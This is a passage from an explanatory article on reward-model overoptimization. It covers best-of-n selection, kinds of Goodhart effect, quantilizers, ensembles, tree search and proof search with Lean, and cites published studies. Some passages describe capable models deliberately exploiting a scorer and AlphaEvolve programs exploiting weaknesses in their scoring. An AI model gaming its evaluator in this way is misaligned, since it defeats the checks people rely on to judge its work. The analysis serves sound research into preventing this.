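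The new formula describes only the height of the peak, not whether true quality then falls or levels off. This matters because selecting harder past the peak makes answers worse if quality falls, but only wastes computation if it levels off. In the mathematical model, quality levels off if the proxy is ideal, meaning that it scores each answer at exactly its expected quality given the comparisons. The average proxy score of the selected answers then equals their average true quality, so raising the proxy score can't lower the quality. The reward models that Gao and colleagues trained in the ordinary way were not ideal in this sense, and the gold scores of the selected answers fell.

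### How a gold model differs from people

Using a gold model in place of people is convenient, but it makes the test less demanding. Gao and colleagues point out that reward models tend to resemble one another. Their gold model and proxies were all versions of GPT-3, so a proxy may have shared some of the gold model's mistakes, which the test would not count as errors. The 2026 experiments reduce this problem somewhat, because the gold model came from the Llama family and the proxies from the Qwen family.

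People can also pick answers that only look like what they want. In an earlier OpenAI experiment, human feedback taught a simulated robot hand to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it. A test that treats the labels as the truth can't detect this kind of failure. Human raters also disagree with each other and sometimes with themselves, whereas the labels in the main gold-model experiments were perfectly consistent.

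Inconsistent labels matter a good deal. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), which simulated human feedback with language models, trained reward models on three sets of preferences: one from crowdworkers, one from a varied and deliberately noisy mix of simulated raters, and one from GPT-4 with a single prompt. It then increased the optimization against each reward model, using best-of-n and two training methods, and had the same kind of rater that supplied the preferences judge the results.

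With crowdworkers as the raters, answers improved and then got worse as selection got stronger. The noisy simulated raters reproduced this pattern. With GPT-4 as the rater, there was no decline, and best-of-1,024 looked much better than reinforcement learning, although the crowdworkers had ranked reinforcement learning higher. GPT-4 matched the crowdworkers' majority view slightly more often than a single crowdworker did (68% against 66%), so it wasn't a poor imitation of human judgment. But it was far more consistent, with a single GPT-4 judgment differing from the majority of repeated judgments 10% of the time, compared with 35% for people.

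Experiments with a consistent gold model may make overoptimization look milder than it would be with human labels. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* reports that the AlpacaFarm team found best-of-n got worse beyond *n* = 16 with 25% label noise, which is roughly the level of disagreement among real annotators.

Aouad and colleagues also added noise, which flipped about a third of their labels, and the peak still grew with $\sqrt{\log M}$. The two results are compatible because a peak can keep rising with more data and still come at a small *n* when data are scarce. Their noise also mostly flipped comparisons between answers of similar quality, where a wrong label does less harm.

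### What human raters thought of the selected answers

Selection still had some benefit, although quality declined after the peak. In the *AlpacaFarm* tests, crowdworkers preferred the model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model 44% of the time without selection and 51% of the time with best-of-n. The paper labels the 51% result best-of-1,024 in one place and best-of-16 in another, so we can't use it to tell how much quality fell between 16 and 1,024 samples. Some of the gain may reflect length, because best-of-16 roughly doubled the average answer, from 278 characters to 570, and the crowdworkers tended to prefer longer answers.

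OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reported an earlier test with human raters, using summaries of Reddit posts. Researchers drew up to 2,048 summaries per post from a 1.3-billion-parameter model, selected the best according to each of several scorers, and measured how much people liked the selected summaries. The scorers were reward models and ROUGE, a standard formula that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person. With more summaries to choose from, human approval peaked sooner and at a much lower level under ROUGE than under any of the reward models, and then declined much faster.

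The team also measured how often ROUGE agreed with people about which of two summaries was better. Agreement was about 57% for summaries from ordinary models but fell to about 50%, no better than chance, for summaries from a model already trained on human feedback. The reward models still agreed with people 62% of the time on those better summaries. A scorer that helps weed out poor answers can therefore be useless for ranking the good ones, which are all that remain after strong selection.

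Reinforcement learning optimized much harder against the same kind of reward model. Light training improved the summaries, but with stronger training, human approval fell behind the reward model's predictions. With the strongest training, the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with human preferences. One of these heavily trained models had a KL divergence of 250 from the original model, which best-of-n would need about 10¹⁰⁹ draws to reach.

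KL divergence exaggerates the contrast between best-of-n and reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learning also changes a model in ways unrelated to the score. When the researchers compared the two methods at the same average reward, human raters found the summaries about equally good. Consistent with this, Gao and colleagues later found that the two methods produced similar curves when they plotted true quality against the proxy score. Quality seems to depend more on how far a method raises the proxy score than on which method is used, and best-of-n doesn't raise it very far at any practical *n*.

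### When answers are simply right or wrong

Mathematics and programming problems allow a test without human raters or a gold model, because each answer is either right or wrong. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) used a collection of 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem with a language model. The problems ranged from school arithmetic to competition programming. They scored every answer with six reward models from the top of a public ranking, and simulated best-of-n by repeatedly drawing *n* answers from each collection.

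As *n* grew, the chance that at least one of the *n* answers was correct rose quickly, but the accuracy of the answer that the reward model selected often rose more slowly, levelled off or fell. In many cases the gap between the two widened with *n*, because the language model produced correct answers but the reward model scored incorrect ones higher.

The results varied with the reward model, and one of the six caused declines particularly often. Yano and colleagues explain the variation by showing that accuracy can follow four different courses:

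| Does a correct answer usually outscore a wrong one? | Are the very highest scores mostly for correct answers? | Accuracy as *n* grows |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Rises steadily |
| Yes | No | Rises, then falls |
| No | Yes | Falls, then rises |
| No | No | Falls steadily |

The first column determines whether best-of-2 beats a single draw, and the second determines what happens at very large *n*. Testing a reward model on pairs of answers therefore helps predict how well best-of-2 will work, but helps very little with best-of-1,000. In the data, correct answers had higher scores on average, but wrong answers' scores were often more spread out, which suggests that the second row may apply. In that row, wrong answers dominate the very highest scores, and the theory predicts that accuracy eventually falls toward zero instead of leveling off, however good the reward model's judgment is on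 average.

Answers may not get worse until selection is much stronger, though, and many of the measured curves were still rising or flat. These results also concern learned reward models, not pass/fail verifiers such as software tests.

### Models that could write for the scorer

In all of these best-of-n experiments, the scorer alone chooses among the language model's answers. Gao and colleagues thought their models weren't capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately, but that later systems might well be. They warned that their formulas could then stop holding. The experiments by Aouad and colleagues don't settle this, because they used a small model, with 4 billion parameters, to write the answers.

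A more capable model might work out what the scorer rewards and write every draft accordingly. The best-of-n formula for KL divergence would then understate how strongly the answers are optimized for the scorer, because much of that optimization would already be in the base distribution. A kettle seller using such a model could pass the peak in answer quality at *n* = 4, even if that setting looks safe on a curve measured with a weaker model.

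## Why does selection find the scorer's mistakes, and what reduces this?

The email with the highest sales forecast out of 1,000 emails may be very good, or its forecast may be much too high, since an overestimate raises an email's rank just as much as real quality does. Whether stronger selection raises or lowers the true quality of the chosen email depends on what kind of mistakes the scorer makes.

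Researchers usually distinguish four kinds of Goodhart effect. Regressional Goodhart comes from random noise in the score. Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches unusual outputs, for which the score no longer tracks quality. Causal Goodhart occurs when the score measures something that accompanies quality without producing it. If careful sellers write longer emails, length predicts sales, but padding an email won't increase sales. In adversarial Goodhart, a person or a capable model deliberately produces outputs that exploit the score.

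### Random noise

Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves centered on zero. If their variances are $\sigma_V^2$ and $\sigma_X^2$, an output with score *u* has an average true quality of

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = \frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_X^2}\,u$$

When both standard deviations equal 1, a high score is on average half quality and half luck. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The best of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning email has a score of about 4.6 and a true quality of about 2.3. A perfect scorer would have found an email with a quality of about 3.2. Khalaf and colleagues compare this shortfall to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

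The seller will be disappointed by the sales but has still gained from the extra draws, because 100 draws would have given a quality of only 1.8. More noise makes the gain smaller but doesn't reverse it. If the errors had a standard deviation of 3, only a tenth of each score would be quality, and the best of 1,000 emails would have a quality of 1.0. That figure would still rise with *n*, so noise of this kind can't explain why answers get worse.

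### Rare, enormous errors

Noise can undo the gains if it is occasionally enormous. Suppose the seller tests each email on real customers, and one test in 10,000 reaches a hotel chain that orders thousands of kettles regardless of the email. In all other tests, sales measure the email's quality exactly. The winner's average quality is then 2.5 at *n* = 100 and 2.9 at *n* = 1,000. It falls to 1.4 at *n* = 10,000, because a hotel order determines the winner 63% of the time, and is practically zero at *n* = 100,000.

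Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, work out when this happens in general. They call an error heavy-tailed if its probability of exceeding *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-ax}$ with *a* > 0. In one of their models, a program accepts only outputs whose score *X* + *V* passes a threshold *t*, where *X* is the error and *V* the true quality. As the threshold rises,

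$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\mathbb{E}[V \mid X+V\ge t] = \mathbb{E}[V]$$

so extreme selection ends up no better than a random draw. The proof needs three conditions. *X* and *V* must be independent, *V* must have a finite mean, and the tail of *X* must be heavier than that of *V* by more than a factor of *t*. It also uses a slightly stronger version of heavy-tailedness, under which a huge sum of two errors nearly always comes from one huge error.

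Light-tailed errors have the opposite effect. If *X* and *V* are independent, *V* has no upper limit, and the probability that *X* exceeds *t* + 1 becomes negligible compared with the probability that it exceeds *t* as *t* grows, then average true quality grows without limit as the threshold rises. The bell-curve noise above meets this condition on *X*.

A KL penalty doesn't protect against heavy tails. Suppose training raises the probability of a score above *t* to *c*/*t*. This adds at least about *c* to the average score, since each such score is worth more than *t*. The cost in KL divergence is roughly

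$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c}{t\,\bar F(t)}$$

where $\bar F(t)$ is the original probability of a score above *t*. For a heavy-tailed score this cost shrinks to zero as *t* grows. A model can therefore reach any average proxy score while staying as close as you like to the base distribution.

Learned reward models don't seem to have this problem. Kwa and colleagues used an open 7-billion-parameter reward model to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, and the scores roughly followed a bell curve. They also searched for text that would get extreme scores. If 1% of a model's outputs were the best text they found, its KL divergence would be over 13 nats and its average score would rise by less than 0.03. Scorers that measure results in the world are more at risk, since quantities such as stock returns are known to be heavy-tailed. Capping the score would limit the damage, but a trading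 program with capped rewards would have no incentive to limit losses beyond the cap.

### Errors that depend on quality

If a reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, true quality should keep rising as selection gets stronger, but Gao's team saw it fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on quality, although they can't rule out that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the ones they tested.

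Stricter selection can produce worse answers even when the scorer is right on average. In an example adapted from their paper, quality follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scorer is exact for answers more than one standard deviation from the mean. For the rest, it makes random errors that have a standard deviation of 2 and average zero at every level of quality. The top 37% of answers by score have an average quality of about 0.7, but the top 0.1% average only about 0.4, because nearly all the highest scores belong to near-average answers that the scorer has overrated.

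Reward models make such errors because their developers train them on typical answers, so nothing in the training corrects the scores of unusual ones. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) points out that reward models favor some kinds of formatting and other surface patterns that have little to do with whether the reasoning is correct. The highest-scoring answer is usually a typical one at *n* = 4, but at *n* = 1,000 it comes from the top fraction of a percent, where an unusual answer with a badly inflated score can beat every good one.

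### How much error a given amount of selection can expose

Huang and colleagues bound the scorer's average error on the outputs that best-of-*n* selects. They write ε² for the scorer's squared error, averaged over the model's ordinary outputs. Best-of-*n* makes no output more than *n* times as likely, so the average squared error among the selected outputs is at most *n*ε², and the average size of the error is at most √*n* × ε.

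Suppose a scorer rates emails correctly on a scale from 0 to 1, except that it gives a 1 to emails with false guarantees, which deserve a 0. If one email in 1,000 contains a false guarantee, ε² is 0.001 and ε is about 0.03, so the scorer looks excellent. But at *n* = 1,000, the bound on the winners' average error is 1, the full length of the scale, and the seller sends a false guarantee 63% of the time.

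Reinforcement learning trains the model toward the tilted distribution, which has no such fixed limit. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) shows that the quality lost to an imperfect scorer depends on the exponential of the error divided by the penalty β. A two-point error multiplies an email's relative probability by 7.4 when β is 1 and by 55 when β is 0.5.

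Drawing too few samples has its own cost, because good answers may never turn up. Huang and colleagues describe how hard they are to find with a coverage number,

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\!\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{p(y)}\right]$$

where π* is the distribution the designer would like to match and *p* is the base distribution. If 1% of the model's emails are good and π* samples only from those, without changing their relative probabilities, *C* is 100. Leaving out constants and logarithms, best-of-n on a 0-to-1 scale falls short of π* by at most

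$$\frac{C}{n} + \sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$$

As *n* grows, the first term shrinks and the second increases. They balance when *n* is about $(C/\varepsilon)^{2/3}$, which leaves a shortfall of about $(C\varepsilon^2)^{1/3}$.

No selection method can guarantee a shortfall below $\tfrac14\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$, because every method does at least this badly on some scorer with that error. As scorers improve, the best-of-n guarantee improves more slowly than this lower bound. Cutting ε by a factor of 1,000 cuts the lower bound by a factor of 1,000 but the best-of-n guarantee by only a factor of 100.

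Huang and colleagues also prove that best-of-n can lose about √*n* × ε in the worst case. For any large *n*, they construct a task where it loses this much, even though the model produces good answers fairly often. On tasks where the scorer's top-ranked answers are good, best-of-n can keep improving as *n* grows.

### A pessimistic alternative

Their own method avoids the growing term by limiting how far a high score can raise an answer's probability. It aims for the distribution

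$$\pi(y) = p(y)\,\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{\hat r(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\hat r$ is the proxy score, β sets the caution, and λ is the cutoff that makes the probabilities add up to 1. An answer that scores below the cutoff has no chance. Above it, the multiplier grows in a straight line with the score, where the tilted distribution would grow exponentially. To sample from this distribution, the program draws *n* answers, uses their scores to estimate λ, and then goes through answers one by one, accepting each with a probability proportional to its multiplier.

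The number of draws and the strength of selection are now separate settings. With a fixed β, extra draws make the sampling more accurate, and quality never drops below a guaranteed level. With the ideal β, the shortfall is the smallest possible, up to a constant. But the ideal β depends on *C* and ε, which the designer usually doesn't know.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, with up to 8,192 draws per problem. The table shows how accuracy changed relative to a single draw, for two language models and for the smallest and largest of four reward models.

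| Language model | Reward model | Best-of-8,192 | Pessimistic method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | Smallest (OASST) | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Phi-3-Mini | Largest (ArmoRM) | +13.1% | +12.4% |
| Mistral-7B | Smallest (OASST) | −12.1% | +4.2% |
| Mistral-7B | Largest (ArmoRM) | +63.7% | +53.2% |

With the weak scorer, best-of-*n* did worse than no selection, and pessimism prevented the loss. With the strong scorer, plain best-of-*n* did slightly better than the pessimistic method for Phi-3-Mini and much better for Mistral. The comparison gives the pessimistic method an advantage, because the researchers chose its best β but left *n* at 8,192 for best-of-*n*. They found that best-of-*n* with a well-chosen *n* performs about as well as the pessimistic method. Switching to a better scorer made far more difference than switching methods.

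### Average quality or win rate?

Sriraman and Block judge best-of-n more favorably because they measure success differently. They judge a method by its win rate against ordinary draws from the model, and a scorer by how often it misranks a random pair of ordinary answers. They argue that human preference data only show which of two answers is better, so the numbers behind "average quality" are partly invented by the people who fit the reward model.

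On this measure, best-of-n with a well-tuned *n* is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. The pessimistic method can do arbitrarily worse. But they agree that drawing too many samples can make answers worse through overoptimization, and the part of their bound that comes from the scorer's errors grows in proportion to *n*.

The two measures differ most when a few outputs matter far more than the rest. Suppose a false guarantee leads to a lawsuit that costs 10,000 times what an ordinary email earns. A scorer that ranks false guarantees highest but is otherwise perfect ranks only about one pair of emails in 500 wrongly. With this scorer, best-of-10 sends a false guarantee about 1% of the time. Its win rate falls only from about 91% to 90%, because win rate counts a ruinous email the same as one that is slightly worse than its rival. But its average profit becomes a loss of about 100 times what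 an ordinary email earns.

Win rate is a sensible measure for a chatbot whose worst answers are dull, but a poor one for a system whose rare mistakes do serious damage. Sriraman and Block acknowledge that ranking pairs accurately does not guarantee high average quality. When answers are either right or wrong, win rate and average quality rank methods the same way, and a tuned best-of-n does well on both, which helps explain why the two methods came out close on GSM8K.

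### Choosing how hard to select

The simplest remedy is to stop at the right *n*. Khalaf and colleagues offer a procedure called HedgeTune for finding it. The designer collects a sample of outputs with both proxy scores and true quality, and converts each proxy score to a percentile *u*. If *r*(*u*) is the average true quality at that percentile, best-of-n has an average quality of

$$f(n) = \int_0^1 r(u)\,n\,u^{n-1}\,du$$

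The procedure looks for the value of *n* at which the slope of this curve is zero.

This curve can have more than one turning point. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that it has at most one, which would make the peak easy to find, but the theorem is too general as stated. Suppose answers are good if they rank between the 40th and 70th percentiles or in the top 1%, and bad otherwise. The formula then gives 31% good answers at *n* = 1, 35% at *n* = 2, 12% at *n* = 10 and 63% at *n* = 100, so a designer who stopped at the first peak would choose *n* = 2.

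Getting enough labels is a bigger difficulty. At *n* = 1,000, 95% of winners come from the top 0.3% of outputs. A seller who measured real sales for 500 emails would have only one or two that good, too few to tell much about how best-of-1,000 will perform. The best *n* also varies from prompt to prompt.

Soft best-of-n, which picks randomly among the draws with a preference for high scores, gives the designer a second setting. Khalaf and colleagues tested it on 60,000 answers to a single prompt. They made the proxy score equal to true quality except in the top few percent, where higher scores meant lower quality. Even with only the top 5% wrong, soft best-of-n with a tuned setting got about 10% more true quality than best-of-n from around 50 draws onward. In a second test with trained reward models, it reached the peak in true quality without the later fall. When a reward model consistently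 gave worse answers higher scores, the best setting was to ignore the scores and pick at random, so tuning can only keep such a scorer from doing harm.

### Correcting the score

An ensemble scores each output with several separately trained reward models. If their errors are independent, averaging the scores cancels some of the noise. With four scorers in the earlier bell-curve example, the top-scoring of 1,000 emails would have a true quality of 2.9 instead of 2.3. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that as more reward models are averaged, the resulting quality approaches that of a perfect scorer, and the gap shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of models. The proof assumes that the models are right on average across training runs. If every model learned from customers who fell for false guarantees, adding more models would reproduce the same mistake.

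Averaging also lets a large error in one model affect the choice. If one scorer in five overrates an email by 10 points, the average is still 2 points too high, which may be enough for that email to be selected. Taking the lowest of the five scores removes this error. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compared these options using up to 12,500 answers for each of 1,000 prompts, with a gold model in place of people. Best-of-n showed no overoptimization with the lowest score, or with an average that included a penalty for disagreement. With 25% of the training labels wrong, plain averaging did lead to overoptimization. Reinforcement learning led to overoptimization even with the lowest score or the disagreement penalty, unless the researchers added a small KL penalty.

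Yu and colleagues instead lower the scores of unfamiliar answers. They train a small second network to reproduce the reward model's internal activity on ordinary answers. Its error is larger on answers unlike those it was trained on, so the error measures how unfamiliar an answer is. The program subtracts a multiple of that error from the reward model's score and picks the answer with the highest result.

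They tested this with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and the small OASST reward model that had performed poorly in Huang and colleagues' work. The table shows the accuracy of the selected answer at *n* = 512.

| Test | Reward model only | Reward model with penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder math) | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

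The reward model alone had peaked at 79.3% on GSM8K with fewer draws, so the penalty recovered all the accuracy lost to overoptimization. On the other two tests, picking the most familiar answer and ignoring the reward model worked best (last column), even though Yu and colleagues had trained the second network only on GSM8K answers. Much of the benefit may therefore come from avoiding a reward model that did more harm than good at high *n*, and the penalty might add less to a good one.

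A familiar email is also not always safe. False guarantees are a common advertising trick, so the second network may rate an email that contains one as ordinary and penalize an original, honest email more.

### Quantilizers

All of these corrections require some knowledge of the scorer's mistakes, but a quantilizer limits the damage without that knowledge. It ranks the possible outputs by score and picks at random from the top fraction *q* of the base distribution, without further favoring the highest scores. The idea comes from Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes it.

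The guarantee takes one line to derive. Restricting the choice to the top fraction *q* makes each output in it 1/*q* times as likely and rules out the rest, so no output's probability *Q*(*y*) exceeds *p*(*y*)/*q*. For any cost *c*(*y*) that is never negative,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c] = \sum_y Q(y)\,c(y) \le \frac{1}{q}\sum_y p(y)\,c(y) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_p[c]}{q}$$

Choosing from the top 10% therefore has at most ten times the expected harm of an ordinary draw, and choosing from the top 1% at most 100 times. These limits hold for every kind of harm at once, including kinds the designer never thought of. MIRI adds that no other method with the same limit on expected harm can achieve a higher expected score.

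Best-of-n has a similar bound, with *n* in place of 1/*q*. The next table compares the two for the kettle emails, assuming that emails with false guarantees always rank highest and that scores follow a bell curve.

| Method | Limit on expected cost, relative to one draw | Chance of a false guarantee | Average score (standard deviations above the mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-10 | 10 times | 1% | 1.5 |
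| Quantilizer, top 10% | 10 times | 1% | 1.8 |
| Best-of-1,000 | 1,000 times | 63% | 3.2 |
| Quantilizer, top 0.1% | 1,000 times | 100% | 3.4 |

A quantilizer is safe only if *q* is large. The seller sends only false guarantees when *q* is 0.1%, and at 10% gives up nearly half of the possible gain in score to keep the risk at 1%. Drawing more samples doesn't weaken the quantilizer's guarantee, which is its practical advantage over best-of-n. Sriraman and Block's remedy for overoptimization works the same way. The program draws *n* answers and picks at random from the top 1/*M* of them, so the part of their bound that comes from scorer errors depends on *M* instead of growing with *n*.

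The guarantee is relative to the base distribution, so it gives little protection if ordinary outputs are already dangerous. MIRI also warns that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. They can struggle with long tasks partly because the bound covers only a single choice. A program that picks from the top 10% at each of ten steps can make a particular sequence of steps up to ten billion times as likely as under the base distribution.

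## What does tree search add, and how much depends on the verifier?

Best-of-n scores only finished outputs, so it uses as much computation on an email with a hopeless first sentence as on a promising one. Tree search scores unfinished outputs and extends only the better ones. The effects of selecting at each step multiply, as they do for a quantilizer that chooses ten times in a row, so tree search can select much more strongly than best-of-n while generating the same amount of text. It also gives the scorer many more chances to make a mistake.

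### Beam search and Monte Carlo tree search

The simplest kind of tree search is beam search. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) describes a version that builds solutions to math problems one step at a time. The model proposes *K* first steps, a scorer ranks them, and the program keeps the best *b*. The model then writes *K*/*b* continuations of each, making *K* candidates again, and the cycle repeats until the kept solutions are complete. With *K* = 64 and *b* = 8, the kettle seller's program would keep the best eight of 64 opening sentences, write eight second sentences for each, and keep the best eight of the resulting 64 drafts.

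Beam search never returns to a draft it has dropped. Monte Carlo tree search keeps every draft in a tree and can go back to a neglected one. In the version that Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) use in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, the program starts from the blank page and moves down the tree, each time taking the branch with the highest value of

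$$v + c\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{parent}}}}{N+1}$$

Here *v* is the average score of what the program has found along the branch, *P* is the probability the model gives to the step, *N* is the number of visits to the branch, and $N_{\text{parent}}$ is the number of visits to the point it grows from. The second term favors branches with few visits, and the constant *c* sets how strongly. When the program reaches the end of a branch, the model writes several possible next steps and the scorer rates them. The program then uses the result to update the average of every earlier step on the path.

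Suppose *c* = 1 and the program has visited two opening sentences for the kettle email a total of nine times. Opening A has an average score of 0.6 from eight visits, and the model gives it a probability of 0.2. Opening B has a score of 0.4 from one visit and a probability of 0.3. The formula gives 0.67 for A and 0.85 for B, so the program explores B, although its average is lower. If the new continuation scores 0.2, B's average drops to 0.3 and its value in the formula to 0.62, so the program goes back to A.

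### Scoring a step or scoring a result

Both methods need a score for unfinished work. A process reward model estimates whether each step is correct. An outcome-supervised value model is trained on finished solutions marked right or wrong, and estimates the chance that an unfinished solution will end in the right answer. A true but useless step can therefore score well on the first model without raising the second model's estimate.

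Finished solutions are easy to label when the answers are known, but labeling individual steps takes more work because someone has to read the reasoning. *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Reward-guided Tree Search* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a common shortcut: a program completes the solution several times from a given step and labels the step by whether the completions reach the right answer. A process reward model trained this way is closer to predicting the final result than its name suggests. The same team trained its own scorer only on finished solutions and found that it could also judge single steps to some extent.

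### Why selection at every step compounds

Suppose a program writes a 20-sentence kettle email by drawing eight candidates for each sentence and keeping the one with the highest score. Best-of-8 can make any one sentence at most eight times as likely. Over 20 sentences the limits multiply, so a particular email can become up to $8^{20}$ (about $10^{18}$) times as likely. The program draws only 160 sentences, as much text as eight complete emails.

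| Method | Text written, in complete emails | Largest possible increase in an email's probability | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | 8 | 8 times | 1.2 |
| Best-of-160 | 160 | 160 times | 4.1 |
| Best of 8 at each of 20 sentences | 8 | about 10¹⁸ times | 24.1 |

Each choice of sentence adds 1.2 nats to the total KL divergence. Best-of-n sampling would need about 80 billion complete emails to reach the same total, which is well above the about 10 nats at which summaries began to get worse in OpenAI's reinforcement learning experiments.

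Few outputs come near the upper limit. If a false guarantee can appear only in the last sentence, and the model writes it there once in 1,000 times, choosing among eight candidates raises its probability to at most 0.8%. Tree search has its largest effect on outputs that take several unlikely steps in a row. Suppose the most persuasive fraud needs three sentences: an invented safety scare about rival kettles, an invented laboratory test and a false guarantee. If the model writes each with 5% probability once the previous one is in place, the full sequence appears in one email in 8,000. Choosing the best of eight complete emails would raise this to about one in 1,000. Choosing among eight candidates for each sentence would raise it to about one in 26, if the scorer always ranks the fraudulent sentence highest.

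This removes much of the reassurance that best-of-n's limit offers about rare, dangerous outputs. Choosing the best of eight at each of seven steps could make an output up to two million times more likely, so the limit doesn't rule out search often producing a plan that the model alone produces once in a million outputs. A long plan's improbability is also likely to be spread over many steps.

### Search with an exact checker

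Strong selection is least worrying when the verifier rejects every wrong answer, and proof checkers come closest to this. In Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, a user builds a proof by applying tactics, which are small programs that transform what remains to be proved. A small core program then checks the finished proof.

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that searches for Lean proofs. A network with 3 billion parameters reads the current state of a proof, proposes tactics, and estimates how many more tactics the proof will take. The program around it runs the proposed tactics in Lean, adds the resulting states to a tree, and uses the estimates to decide where to search next. Some tactics split a problem into parts that all need proofs. *Lectures on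 AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that the search then works on the part that looks hardest, since the proof can't be completed without it.

AlphaProof thus has two scorers, but only Lean determines what counts as a proof. If the network's estimates are wrong, the search may waste time or miss a proof, but it won't return a false one. More search therefore helps, without the later decline seen when searching against a reward model. Raising the budget from two minutes to 12 hours per problem on one of Google's AI chips increased the share of problems solved by more than 10 percentage points, both on past International Mathematical Olympiad problems and on those from the Putnam, a competition for undergraduates. At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry. Together with a separate geometry system, it earned a silver medalist's score after several days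 of computation.

AlphaProof's developers first trained its network to predict code and mathematical text, then to imitate human proofs, and then by reinforcement learning on about 80 million formal problems, so it is not strictly a predictor. With only 300 search simulations, the final version solves about 30% of the past Olympiad problems, a higher share than earlier versions solved with vastly more simulations. Training had given the network much of the benefit of search.

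FunSearch, another Google DeepMind system, is a cleaner example of a wrapper doing the optimizing, because the language model's weights never change. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, paired a model trained on code with an "evaluate" function that runs each candidate program and scores the result. The system prompts the model with two high-scoring programs, the model writes a new one, and the system stores it with its score if it runs and discards it otherwise. One test was the cap set problem, which is to choose as many points as possible from a certain kind of grid with no three in a line. After about a million samples, FunSearch had found a set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any known before.

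FunSearch works on whole programs instead of partial ones, but its selection compounds in a similar way. Each round's prompt includes winning programs from earlier rounds, so good programs become more likely even before the new round's selection. The best-of-n limit applies only to draws from a fixed prompt, so it doesn't bound how far a million samples can move the system from where it started.

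Later systems have extended both approaches. AlphaEvolve, described in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), uses several language models to improve a piece of Python code's score on an evaluation function that the system cannot modify. The prover *Aristotle* (2025) combines proof search with informal reasoning and reached gold-medal level on the 2025 Olympiad problems. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that two other provers, AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent, each solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam. Aristotle and AxiomProver have also formalized solutions to open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

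These methods need a task whose results a program can score. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) lists algorithms, proofs, code and compiler optimization as good candidates, and notes that the approach works only where evaluators exist.

### Proving the wrong statement

Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement matches what the mathematician meant. For example, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0 in Lean. If a translator writes a claim about differences using natural numbers, the result may be easy to prove even though the intended claim is false. A mistake can also make the assumptions contradict each other, so that any conclusion follows. A strong search is likely to find these loopholes because the mistaken statement may have a much shorter proof than the intended one.

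Wang and colleagues say that translating ordinary mathematics into formal language remains a significant challenge. Translation errors matter less during training. A language model translated about a million problems for AlphaProof, and Hubert and colleagues point out that even an unfaithful translation is a valid problem to practice on. For testing, they used statements that people had formalized by hand, including a corrected version of a public benchmark.

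The usual safeguard is to fix the statement before the search begins. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that formalized seven theorems from two research papers on Erdős problems. The system took the target statements from a separate file, and its output could not contain "sorry", the Lean keyword that stands in for a missing proof. For the Erdős problems in *LEAP* (2026), the formal statements came from the public project Formal Conjectures. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes adding a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis to Lean's mathematical library. When the statement is fixed in advance, a reader can trust a Lean proof after checking only the statement and the definitions it uses. For *LeanMarathon*, that means not having to check about 27,000 lines of proofs.

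With FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, the scoring function replaces the statement, and getting it right can be most of the work. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), by mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve, explains that the system optimizes whatever the scoring program measures. Revising that program until it matched their mathematical goal was the most time-consuming part of their project. The experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* usually began with a clear objective, such as packing as many equal spheres as possible around another, but spent months discovering constraints they had not thought to state. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) calls the choice of verifier critical, partly because AlphaEvolve's programs sometimes exploited weaknesses in how they were scored.

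### Verifiers that accept some wrong answers

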